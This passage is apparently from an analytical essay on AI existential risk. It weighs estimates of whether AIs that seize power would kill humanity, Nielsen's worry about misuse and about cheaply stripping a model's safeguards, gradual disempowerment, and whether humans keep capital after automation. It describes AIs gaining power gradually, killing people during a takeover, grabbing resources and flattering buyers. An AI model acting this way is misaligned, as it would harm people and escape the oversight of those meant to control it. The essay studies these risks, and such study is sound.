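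One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought that if everyone dies, the most likely reason is that killing them helps the AI take over. An AI only a little smarter than humanity would face missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. The reader added that the leaders of a human coup spare the population because they need people to rule, whereas an AI would have no such need. Greenblatt replied that coups are surprisingly bloodless, often because avoiding bloodshed is the plotters' best strategy. He noted that an AI could also build up power gradually, and that killing large numbers of people early on would only provoke a stronger response. The reader's argument is stronger if the AI has to win a sudden contest against people who are on guard, and weaker if nobody notices the contest until it is nearly over.

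### Using up what people need

An AI with nothing to fear from people might still kill them without meaning to. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you but has other uses for your atoms. Plants and animals, for example, could be burned for energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't redone for years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area. Earth would also freeze if the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors.

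Soares argues that an indifferent AI would harvest Earth's energy even though the rest of the universe holds far more. It would not have to choose between them, and would harvest Earth as long as it got out more energy than it put in. Speed would also matter to it, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach, and an earlier start would let it reach more of them.

Greenblatt accepts that AIs with effectively all the power and no reason at all to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or dismantled the biosphere. He and Christiano disagree with Soares about whether AIs would lack any such reason.

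AIs would give up very little by sparing people. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth fit to live on would delay the AIs by more like a month than a year, and that killing people would gain them between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. The AIs could lose even less by keeping people in a shelter while wrecking the planet, or by scanning people's brains and running them as software, which might use a trillionth of those resources. An AI that cared about people only very slightly could therefore still think them worth saving.

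Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend much more than that on protecting nature, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects the preferences of advanced AIs to be messy too, and thinks there are many ways they might come to care a little about the civilisation that made them. Greenblatt adds that AIs might keep people alive in exchange for payment, for example from aliens the AIs met later. Both also take seriously stranger kinds of trade, with beings the AI could never contact but whose choices it could predict.

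Soares has two replies. First, giving an AI even a tiny concern for people that lasts as it becomes more capable is almost as hard as aligning it completely, and nobody is on track to do that. Second, an AI that cared about something like humans might well improve them, just as people who set out to preserve nature might end up abolishing the suffering of wild animals. Soares would count replacing humanity with an optimised facsimile as killing it. He does not claim to be confident that people would not end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, and he says his essay explains only why an *indifferent* AI would kill everyone. The claim that death is nearly certain therefore also needs the premise that no AI people are likely to build will care about them even slightly. Christiano says he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify such confidence.

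A commenter on Greenblatt's notes raised a better objection, I think, than any that Soares makes in his essay.

Sparing Earth might take only a billionth of the resources AIs could reach, but a billionth could be a whole galaxy. An AI that cared only slightly about humans might still prefer the galaxy, just as someone who values a peach at five dollars and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to set aside a tiny share of one's resources however much one has, not a faint preference that a better offer would outweigh. He observed that even people who care mostly about total welfare probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics answered that this is a quirk of human minds, which training would be unlikely to reproduce in a superintelligence. Nobody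 has yet observed an AI with enough resources to settle the question.

An AI that cared slightly about humans might also fail to save any of them. It could be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered greatly to it, or it might never act on its concern, just as large organisations seldom do small good deeds unrelated to their business. Several AIs might be racing one another. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' lead would gain AIs as a group almost nothing but might win one of them a much larger share.

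Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive is enough at about 80 per cent, which gives roughly 70 per cent for both. After adjusting for AIs that care a great deal and AIs that do not want rapid growth, he arrives at a 15 per cent chance that industrial growth kills everyone. He adds about 4 per cent for AIs that actively want to kill people or to alter them beyond recognition, perhaps because training left them with odd preferences about humans. With the 5 per cent for killing during the takeover, that comes to roughly 25 per cent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die anyway, so the average share of people who die is

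0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.5

### Destruction with no AI in charge

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen (2025) thinks that arguments about takeover distract people from a more basic danger. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola, passes between people who have no symptoms and evades known vaccines. If the system helps, most of humanity may die even though the system did what its user asked and nobody lost control of it.

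Nielsen uses "recipe for ruin" for any technology that is cheap, easy to make and use, and able to end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that such recipes exist. Companies train their systems to refuse requests like the cultist's, but Nielsen doubts that refusals will protect the world for long, since armies, open-source developers and people who want AI to pursue truth without limits will set different rules. People can also remove the safeguards. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. Nielsen also argues that alignment research may add to the danger, because it makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development.

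This route to mass death skips steps 2 to 4 of the survival argument. It requires that a recipe exists, that AI finds it or makes it easy to follow, and that somebody uses it before others have a defence. As a possible recipe, Nielsen points to mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that would be built from mirror images of ordinary molecules and that immune systems might fail to recognise. Some of the scientists working towards mirror life thought the danger was serious enough that they publicly gave up the work.

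As evidence that somebody would use such a recipe, Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained in science. Its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. One historian reports that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. This is evidence that some people want to kill on that scale, but also that they can fall far short. Nielsen fears that AI would supply the competence the cult lacked.

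Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they arose. They could control the equipment for making viruses, screen genetic sequences and use AI for defence. He expects this to work in the short term but to fail if AI uncovers dangers faster than institutions can adapt. He gives no probability, and compares current knowledge of the risk with climate science in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists used different toy models and reached opposite conclusions. He also uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions. Even a virus that killed 90 per cent of people would leave about 800 million, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-eighteenth century.

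AIs could also cause mass death by trying to take over and failing. Greenblatt observes that the more rogue AIs there are, the more likely one is to gain from something like a pandemic. Afterwards, neither humans nor AIs might be in charge of much. Carlsmith's six premises cover neither Nielsen's cultist nor the failed takeover, because they require AIs to permanently disempower humanity by seeking power for themselves. In this respect, an argument about survival covers more than an argument about takeover.

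### How much of the risk survives

In another respect it covers much less. On Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, the chance that power-seeking AIs permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070 is about 5.4 per cent. The chance that they also kill everyone is

P(disempowerment) × P(everyone dies, given disempowerment)

Greenblatt had given other figures in comments under Soares's essay. He first gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if they did, they would kill everyone. He later cut the 50 per cent to 20. The table multiplies Carlsmith's 5.4 per cent by each of the published estimates. The 99 per cent in Yudkowsky and Soares's row is an illustration of "everyone dies", not a figure they give.

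| Source | Outcome | Chance given takeover | Multiplied by 5.4% | Share of disempowerment left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, revised comment | More than 99% of people die | 20% | 1.1% | 80% |
| Greenblatt, notes | Everyone dies | 25% | 1.4% | 75% |
| Greenblatt, first comment | Everyone dies | 33% | 1.8% | 67% |
| Christiano | Billions die | 50% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | 99% | 5.3% | 1% |

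Death accounts for nearly all of the risk that Carlsmith describes only on Yudkowsky and Soares's view. On the estimate in Greenblatt's notes, someone who worried only about extinction would ignore three-quarters of the futures in which AIs permanently disempower humanity. The share could be larger for the risk Carlsmith describes, because he includes AIs that grow powerful by selling things, while Greenblatt does not count it as a takeover if AIs gain power through trade and largely keep their side of the deals. Such AIs seem less likely to kill the people they trade with. Christiano's figure is for billions of deaths, so his chance of extinction must be lower than the table suggests.

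These are guesses by people who have read and answered one another, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Greenblatt more than halved his estimate of the probability that more than 99 per cent of people die. Even so, a 1.4 per cent chance that everyone dies is about one in seventy, which is an enormous risk by ordinary standards. Christiano calls the probability of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and Greenblatt does not think moderate disagreements about the figure should change what people do.

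The figure matters more to anyone trying to persuade the public. Another commenter on Soares's essay argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the galaxies. Telling them that death is almost certain, if it is not, would be like a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anybody. He said that every plausible future he saw for humanity after such a takeover involved something he would call death, and that he suspected most people would, on reflection, care about more than their own families' pleasant lives.

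### Survivors

If AIs or a virus killed 99 per cent of people, some 80 million would remain, about as many as live in Germany. They might rebuild, in which case the disaster would not be existential in Ord's sense. Or AIs might confine a few thousand of them to a reserve for ever. "Nearly all humans die" describes both outcomes, though one is a terrible setback and the other is close to the end of human history. Cappelen and colleagues' definition distinguishes them better, because its second kind of case is a population that stays drastically reduced for thousands of years.

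Humanity could also end without any killing. In his first comment, Greenblatt did not count it as killing if AIs let everyone live out a normal lifespan but human civilisation went no further. In his notes, he counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, unless people freely choose it. The same outcome might therefore count as extinction in his notes but not as killing in his first comment.

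Cappelen and colleagues describe several futures in which people survive under or alongside powerful AIs. AIs might run the Earth and leave people to flourish in something like a wildlife refuge, or people might come to worship the AIs like gods. People might flee to Mars, or live on spaceships that keep retreating from AI territory. Some of these lives could be good. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the refuge might not count as survival on some definitions, because it could severely restrict people's autonomy. But someone who cared only about whether humans were alive would not object to it.

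That person would also have no complaint if AIs kept eight billion people alive in permanent misery. Greenblatt mentions that something like this could happen if an AI mistreated people to carry out a threat against someone else who cared about them. He also extends the word "death" to cover cases in which AIs rewrite people's brains without their consent, so that they become extremely different people or suffer something they would think as bad as dying. Under this definition, a person whose brain an AI had rewired to adore it counts as dead, even though their body is still alive.

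## Can the argument rest on human welfare?

An argument based on human welfare can cover disasters less dramatic than extinction. People could grow steadily poorer and worse governed while the world gets richer, because firms and governments no longer need them. This could happen without any AI seizing power or killing anyone.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this might happen. They think that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, though not always justly, but that nothing inherent in these systems makes them do so. People keep these systems serving them partly on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but mainly by doing work the systems cannot run without. A government that let its people starve, for example, would soon have no taxpayers or soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this protection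 is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

Their argument needs no premise about humans steering their future:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences.
2. AI will end most of that dependence.
3. No other protection is sure to replace it.
4. So economies, states and cultures may come to serve people much worse, and leave them much worse off.

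A mill owner in 1830 paid wages because he needed workers, and his workers could buy food because he paid them, whether or not anyone controlled the course of the Industrial Revolution.

Step 1 is an empirical claim about how institutions have worked so far, and step 2 is an empirical claim about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Step 3 is a forecast about law, property and goodwill, which depend on decisions that people have not yet made. The conclusion is about a risk, because it claims only that no protection is *sure*. Concluding that people *will* be badly off would require the stronger premise that every other protection will fail. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that. They call the risk substantial and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, but they think people can still intervene.

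### What wages do

A customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interests, supply it. She can pay for it because she has work of her own to sell. Kulveit and colleagues cite two statistics to support this picture of an economy made up mainly of people making things for other people. Payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

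Earlier machines took over particular tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know which sum to do. AI might do both, and firms would have strong reasons to let it. They could copy an AI for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. They would also pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for the AI. A firm that insisted on human decisions could lose out to faster rivals. Expecting automation could also speed it up, since firms and students would stop investing in skills they thought machines would soon have. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything.

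The two statistics show that most people live by working, but not that wages will vanish or that no other income would replace them. The stability of the labour share through a century of mechanisation counts somewhat against step 2. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI, unlike looms and washing machines, could compete at nearly every mental task, so the past is a poor guide. That argument is reasonable, but the labour share does not support it.

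### Horses

Horses are the standard example of workers who lost their place to machines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, recall that the economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1983 that the role of human labour would shrink as that of horses had. Horses had seemed safe for decades. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even though railways and the telegraph took over some of their jobs.

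Petrol engines then replaced most farm horses. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1960 fewer than 3 million remained. Over roughly the same period, tractors' share of the pulling power on farms rose from about 11 per cent to about 97 per cent. The cropland used to feed horses and mules fell from about 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960. Farmers used much of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, and turned old horse pasture over to cattle.

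Horses never had control over their future. Farmers fed them because they needed them, and nobody had to dislike horses for that to change. According to a World Economic Forum article on "peak horse" (2015), the horse was, at the margin, no longer worth its feed and care.

The fall in numbers is an incomplete guide to how the animals fared. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, found that the number slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats, was about 40 per cent of the number that disappeared from farms between 1948 and 1958. But horses die anyway, and numbers also fall when farmers stop replacing them, which does not harm the foals that are never bred. By 1999 the country had some 5.3 million horses and related animals again, almost all for recreation, and many of them probably had easier lives than a plough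 team. The example is therefore good evidence that creatures lose their claim on land and food when nobody needs their work. It is weaker evidence about welfare, because how well the remaining horses lived depended on their owners' affection.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee think people have protections that horses lacked. People can own capital, vote and revolt, which bears on step 3. They also like dealing with one another, and may keep paying for human coaches, actors and bartenders after machines can do those jobs. Some dependence on people would then remain, which is an objection to step 2. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete here too, noting that some people already describe chatbots as close friends.

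### Living on property

One reviewer of the paper, in a rough forum post called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks humanity could live well without doing any work that the economy needs, as a retired person with savings does. The reviewer argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, competition among them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, because people could cheaply make more computing power to run more AIs. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the proceeds to people.

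But most people own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. The reviewer accepts that wealth would become highly concentrated and objects only to the claim that *all* humans would lose their power. Even if that objection is right, it gives little reassurance about human welfare, because people with no capital are the most likely to go hungry.

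Still, a small share of a huge economy could be a lot. If output grew a hundredfold and the poorer half of humanity received 1 per cent of it, together they would have as much as the whole world produces today. Kulveit and colleagues reply that some necessities would not become plentiful. AIs would need land, energy and raw materials too, and could bid up their prices until people could not afford them, even while entertainment and medicine became very cheap.

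Property might also lose its value or its legal protection. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Although they lost power, few aristocrats went hungry. In a forum thread about *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors expected the assumption about AI rights to be the most important of those under discussion, and the first to start breaking down. If AIs could own property, income would no longer have to flow to humans. The reviewer doubts that competition would force anyone to grant such rights, since an owner can let an AI make money without supervision and still keep the money.

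### States that can do without their citizens

People who own no capital would have to rely on governments. Alaska shows how that might work. Its Permanent Fund, which Alaskans voted for by two to one, pays each eligible resident a yearly dividend from the state's oil revenue. The dividend was $1,884 in 2014. Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest a similar "robot dividend". Economists have since examined such schemes in more detail. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), for example, surveys policies, starting with no intervention, and traces how each would affect inequality as AI goes from a tool people use to a system that does all essential work.

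Such research can show which policies would provide for people, but not whether governments would still want to fund them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive to their people largely because they relied on them. States needed an educated workforce and a motivated army, so they built schools and extended political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for educated citizens also helped to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. If AI firms paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the administration and fighting, governments would have less reason to respond to their citizens. Redistribution might even make matters worse, because citizens would come to depend on government payments while the government depended less on their taxes.

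*Rentier states* get most of their revenue from oil or something like it rather than from taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become more independent of their citizens as they rely on them less. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, goes much further and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are not poor by world standards. Saudis pay no income tax on their wages and have free public health care, but they cannot vote their king out of office. Rentier states are therefore better evidence for a loss of political voice than for a loss of welfare. *Position* also advises passing the tax early, before governments lose their reasons to look after people who no longer work, and this advice doesn't depend on the mistake.

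Step 1 also needs a qualification. American planters depended on the labour of enslaved people and treated them terribly. Dependence gave the planters a reason to keep these people alive, but little reason to treat them well. People have done better when they could withhold what others needed, by striking, leaving, refusing to pay or refusing to fight. So the protection that AI threatens is bargaining power, and people who have little of it have less to lose from this particular change.

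Kulveit and colleagues think AI would also weaken the threat of revolt. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that antagonises them risks a coup. Machines that follow orders would remove that worry, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began. If so, the vote and the threat of revolt, two of the protections horses lacked, depend on human labour being needed, just as wages do. A parliament can outlaw machine policing, but it would have to do so while it still had to listen to voters.

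Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would hardly accept all this quietly. He complains that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down, such as political movements, conflict and changes of mind. He compares expectations of AI to a rumour about a bank. If enough customers believe the bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Expectations of AI could likewise change the course of events before the AI itself does. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into poverty, but it is less reassuring about welfare, because Jedlička expects major social conflict, and people can lose a great deal in a conflict even if they win.

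### Ideas without carriers

Being the only creatures that can carry a culture also protects people. Kulveit and colleagues treat recipes, customs and ideologies as competing for human followers. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses or force them to take part. Until now, even a harmful ideology has needed living followers, and communities that ruined themselves tended to lose out to their neighbours. If AIs could produce ideas and pass them to one another, an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

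This part of the argument has the least evidence. It rests mostly on theories of cultural evolution, along with an incident from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then elicit similar behaviour from Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harms were small. Humans also did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney interesting.

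The reviewer answers that AIs may dominate the supply of culture, but people with money will still dominate demand. Those who let addictive content ruin their lives will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues against this kind of optimism on the grounds that culture forms the preferences by which people judge whether they are flourishing. A gradual change in culture may therefore look to them like a change in what they want, and never feel like a loss.

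That possibility makes welfare harder to measure. If people are well off when they get what they want, an AI-made culture could make them better off by teaching them to want whatever it supplies. If welfare is pleasure, they might do very well with the engrossing virtual worlds and mood-lifting drugs that Kulveit and colleagues imagine. Such a population has clearly lost out only if some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, offers a partial solution. It treats deferring to an AI as a problem only when this leaves people with a distorted picture of reality, values that are not authentically theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. This test works for one person whose earlier values are known, but less well for a generation that grew up with the new ones. Hunger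 doesn't raise this difficulty, so the economic part of the argument is stronger than the cultural part.

### Looking after people nobody needs

Societies already support many people who do not work. Children will work later, and pensioners have worked, can vote, and are the parents of people with jobs, so neither group is entirely without bargaining power. People with disabilities so severe that they will never work are a better test of whether goodwill is enough. Many countries support them out of compassion and a sense of justice, although their treatment has often been poor. This suggests that goodwill can partly replace economic dependence as a reason to support people. But the people who rely on it have always been a minority, with a working majority to pay for their support and insist on it. Nobody knows how well goodwill would protect people if almost everyone relied on it.

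Human welfare might do very well if AIs looked after it. The reviewer thinks Kulveit and colleagues are too quick to treat handing decisions to AI as a loss. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and AIs aligned with people might run things much better, so refusing to hand over control to them could be a grave mistake. On this view, step 3 is too pessimistic, because the AI that removes one protection for people would replace it with a better one.

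That holds only if the AIs are aligned with everyone, not just with their owners. A company with no use for workers could have perfectly obedient AIs and still do nothing for those workers. An AI that tried to do what everyone it affected wanted would protect them, but firms and governments would have to choose to build and use such AIs, and the incentives that worry Kulveit and colleagues encourage them to do something else.

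The reviewer's main objection is that a few people would remain in charge. Dozens of people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states, and if their AIs truthfully told them that competition was about to ruin them, they could presumably agree to stop. The reviewer guesses that a future in which alignment succeeds and everyone is disempowered anyway is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If that is right, most people's welfare would depend on the generosity of a few rich and powerful people. Generosity would take only a small share of their resources, much as sparing humanity would for AIs on Christiano's estimates, but in both cases those in power would still have to want to do it.

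The same post includes the reviewer's attempt to improve the argument. In this version, some twenty companies make the most advanced AIs, and hundreds more adapt them for sale. The AIs do not seek power, but they are not quite truthful, and they spend some of their effort on projects of no value to anyone. Buyers come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People who object either use less AI, and so have a shrinking share of the economy, or change their minds to fit what they are doing. Each person gains on their neighbours while humanity's overall share declines. The reviewer found this more convincing than expected, though still rather less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

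A process this slow would at least leave time to respond. The reviewer thinks people will understand it much better once it begins, and could put millions of highly capable AIs to work on alignment in the meantime. If those AIs were too untrustworthy to make real progress, the danger would instead be an ordinary takeover. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the time would help little, because firms with a stake in automation could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and persuasion while ordinary people had less and less to spend. Both could be right about different countries. A country with strong institutions and early taxes might manage the change well, while one that depended on a single AI company's profits might not.

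### Worse off than what?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, proposes a kind of corporation for AIs. It considers the objection that this would hasten gradual disempowerment by letting AIs control much of the economy. It replies that the gains from automation will go somewhere under any system, so the objector has to say what the better alternative is.

Any claim that people will be worse off needs a baseline, and whether the claim is true can depend on which baseline we choose. Suppose average human welfare is 100 today. Without advanced AI it would settle at 130, and with AI and wise decisions by everyone it could reach 1,000. Instead, machines take over the work, governments pay everyone a modest income, and the average settles at 120, which is better than today but worse than either alternative.

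| Compared with | Baseline score | Difference | Verdict on a future that scores 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | +20 | People are better off. |
| A future without advanced AI | 130 | −10 | People are slightly worse off. |
| The best available future | 1,000 | −880 | People have lost most of what they could have had. |

If the average fell to 20 instead, because people could not afford food or heating, the verdict would be the same in every row. The argument is therefore most secure for a future of severe poverty, but more would have to go wrong to produce that future than any of the others.

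None of the baselines is entirely satisfactory. Comparing the future with today is too lenient, since a century of near-stagnation would count as a success. Comparing it with a future without AI requires a guess about a history that will not happen. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of existential catastrophe use something like the best available future as the baseline. On that baseline, a permanent score of 120 would count as a catastrophe because 88 per cent of the possible welfare would be lost, but so would a permanent score of 130, which loses 87 per cent. Anyone who condemns the automated future on this ground must therefore say that never building advanced AI would be almost as bad. This would not trouble Bostrom, who counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

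The word "available" could also make the argument depend on steering again. A critic might say that if nobody steers, nobody could have chosen the future that scores 1,000, so people never lost it. But that future was available if some set of human decisions would have led to it, even if no one could have coordinated them. This requires only that humans have influence, which the critics accept.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on this demanding baseline for their milder scenario, in which people stay prosperous while their share of the economy shrinks. They write that even if life got no worse than it is now, the loss of human potential would be enormous, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. Their reason is about power, whereas someone arguing from welfare alone could object only that people's lives would have gone better otherwise, and would have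 to show this.

The loss would also have to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. A similar condition applies to welfare. Fifty years of poverty followed by recovery would be terrible to live through, but would not destroy most of the value of the future.

### Whose welfare?

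An average of 120 is compatible with almost any distribution. For example, 99 people in 100 could be at 20 and the other at 10,020. Given what the reviewer and Piketty say about ownership, such an unequal future is a serious possibility, and most people would call it a disaster for nearly everyone in it. An argument about welfare should therefore be about how most people or the worst off fare.

It also matters when people live. If wages first rise and then collapse, as in the model that Kulveit and colleagues use, someone near retirement could benefit from the rise and die before the collapse, while a child born today might start work just as it happens. If the same process took eighty years, most people now alive would gain from it. Anyone who counts only present people might then reasonably favour it.

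Counting later people raises the *non-identity problem*, made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Who is born depends on who meets whom, and when. A world that automates its economy will soon contain different couples and children from a world that does not, so after a few generations hardly anyone in one would have existed in the other. A woman living in 2150 with a score of 120 is not worse off than she would have been without AI, since without AI she would not have been born. The future she lives in can still be worse than the alternative, but it is not worse *for her* unless her life is so bad that she would have been better off never existing. So anyone who says that gradual disempowerment would be bad for distant generations must either accept that a future can be worse without being worse for anybody, or limit the complaint to lives of real misery.

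The number of people also matters. Suppose a plough horse's life scores 1 for welfare and a riding horse's scores 5. On American farms, 26.7 million animals scoring 1 would then have given way to 3 million scoring 5. Average welfare would have risen fivefold, while total welfare fell from 26.7 million to 15 million. Someone who cared only about the average would have to call this progress. The same would be true if humanity dwindled to a few million contented people, kept by machines that were fond of them.

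## Can the argument rest on human resources and influence?

Machines that were fond of people might keep them content, but those people would own nothing, and their comfort would last only as long as the machines stayed fond of them. An argument based on human resources and influence can object to this. It also stays close to Carlsmith, who defines power as whatever helps with many different goals, including money, land, energy and computers. People can hold these things without steering their future. British landowners in 1800, for example, held land but did not steer theirs.

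In terms of resources, his argument becomes:

1. AI systems will try to acquire resources, because resources help with almost any goal.
2. They will succeed so well that people permanently hold only a tiny share of the world's resources.
3. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's reasons for expecting AIs to seek power support step 1 as it stands. The move from step 2 to step 3 is harder to support, because a tiny share of resources can still be a large amount.

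### Shares and amounts

Let G be the world's total resources and s the share of them that people hold. Then people's holdings are

H = s × G

People suffer a *relative* loss when their share, s, falls and an *absolute* loss when the amount they hold, H, falls. Suppose the total is worth 100 today and people hold all of it. AIs then enter the economy, the total grows a thousandfold to 100,000, and the human share falls to 1 per cent. People now hold 1,000, ten times what they had, though AIs hold 99 times as much. If the total had grown only tenfold, the same 1 per cent would have left people with 10, a tenth of what they started with. In general, if the total grows k-fold, people who began with everything lose in absolute terms only if their share falls below 1/k.

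Something like this has already happened to countries. Britain's share of world output is far smaller than it was in 1870, but the average Briton is many times richer.

The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* shows how a small share of a large enough total could make everyone comfortable. If American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to people in other countries, their wealth would have to double 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1 per cent could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take eight years if their wealth doubled every six months. The calculation assumes extraordinary growth and some generosity, but it doesn't assume that ordinary people keep a large share of the wealth.

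### Who would own the machines?

On one view, the human share would not fall at all. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, considered who would own the world once machines were plentiful and could supply every good and service.

They first explain why workers have gained from machines so far. A worker gets less use out of a third hammer than out of the first two, so as the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. This has helped to keep capital's share of income in rich countries between about 20 and 40 per cent. Robots that could use the hammers themselves would end this pattern, because owners could keep adding machines without running short of workers. The owners' share of income would then rise towards 100 per cent.

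Few people own much capital. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel conclude that unless governments tax capital heavily, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or their heirs, especially those who saved the most.

Much of the debate that followed was about which humans would end up with the wealth. The blog Astral Codex Ten had set out a related argument, in which everyone gets equally good investment advice from AIs, so everyone's wealth grows at the same rate and the distribution freezes. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow, because the rich save more and have access to investments that are closed to small savers. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) discusses two of their other claims,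 that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to contain inequality. None of these disputes affects the total human share, s, which stays at 100 per cent as long as people own all the machines, even if one family owns them all.

In his reply, *Dos Capital*, the widely read AI commentator Zvi accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their stated premises but objects to premises they leave unstated. They assume that people will remain the main owners of capital, that people will invest sensibly though machines outthink them, and that everyone will respect property claims of any size indefinitely. Zvi thinks that if AIs are allowed to own capital, the best returns will go to AIs whose job is to get them, and AIs will end up with all the capital.

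Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the same objection in the comments on the original essay. He expects the human share of capital to go to roughly zero. His main source is Beren (2024), *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which also contains the example of the landed aristocracy that *Gradual Disempowerment* uses.

Beren gives several reasons why the aristocrats could not keep their position, even though they owned most of the capital and ran the government. The new wealth came from factories and railways, while the aristocrats held farmland. They could not buy shares in every new business, because much of the growth came from new firms that were hard for outsiders to invest in, just as no one today can buy shares in every start-up.

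Landlords also could not charge the newcomers what the land was worth to them. They had taken nearly all the surplus from tenant farmers because they knew what a field would yield. They did not know what a cotton mill would earn, so the mill owner kept much of the gain. Beren expects capital owners to be in a similar position when they lend to AIs that understand the new economy better than they do.

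Small leaks of this sort add up. If 1 per cent of people's holdings passes to AIs in every round of investment, then after n rounds the human share is

s = 0.99ⁿ

If people lost 1 per cent of their share of the economy in each round, they would keep about 37 per cent of it after 100 rounds and just under 1 per cent after 459. Beren thinks that established owners probably keep less than half of the value in a changing economy. If they lost half each time, seven rounds would bring their share below 1 per cent. People would still not become poorer if the economy doubled in each round, since half of twice as much is the same amount. Beren expects people to live much better during this period, which he thinks could last for decades or centuries, while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

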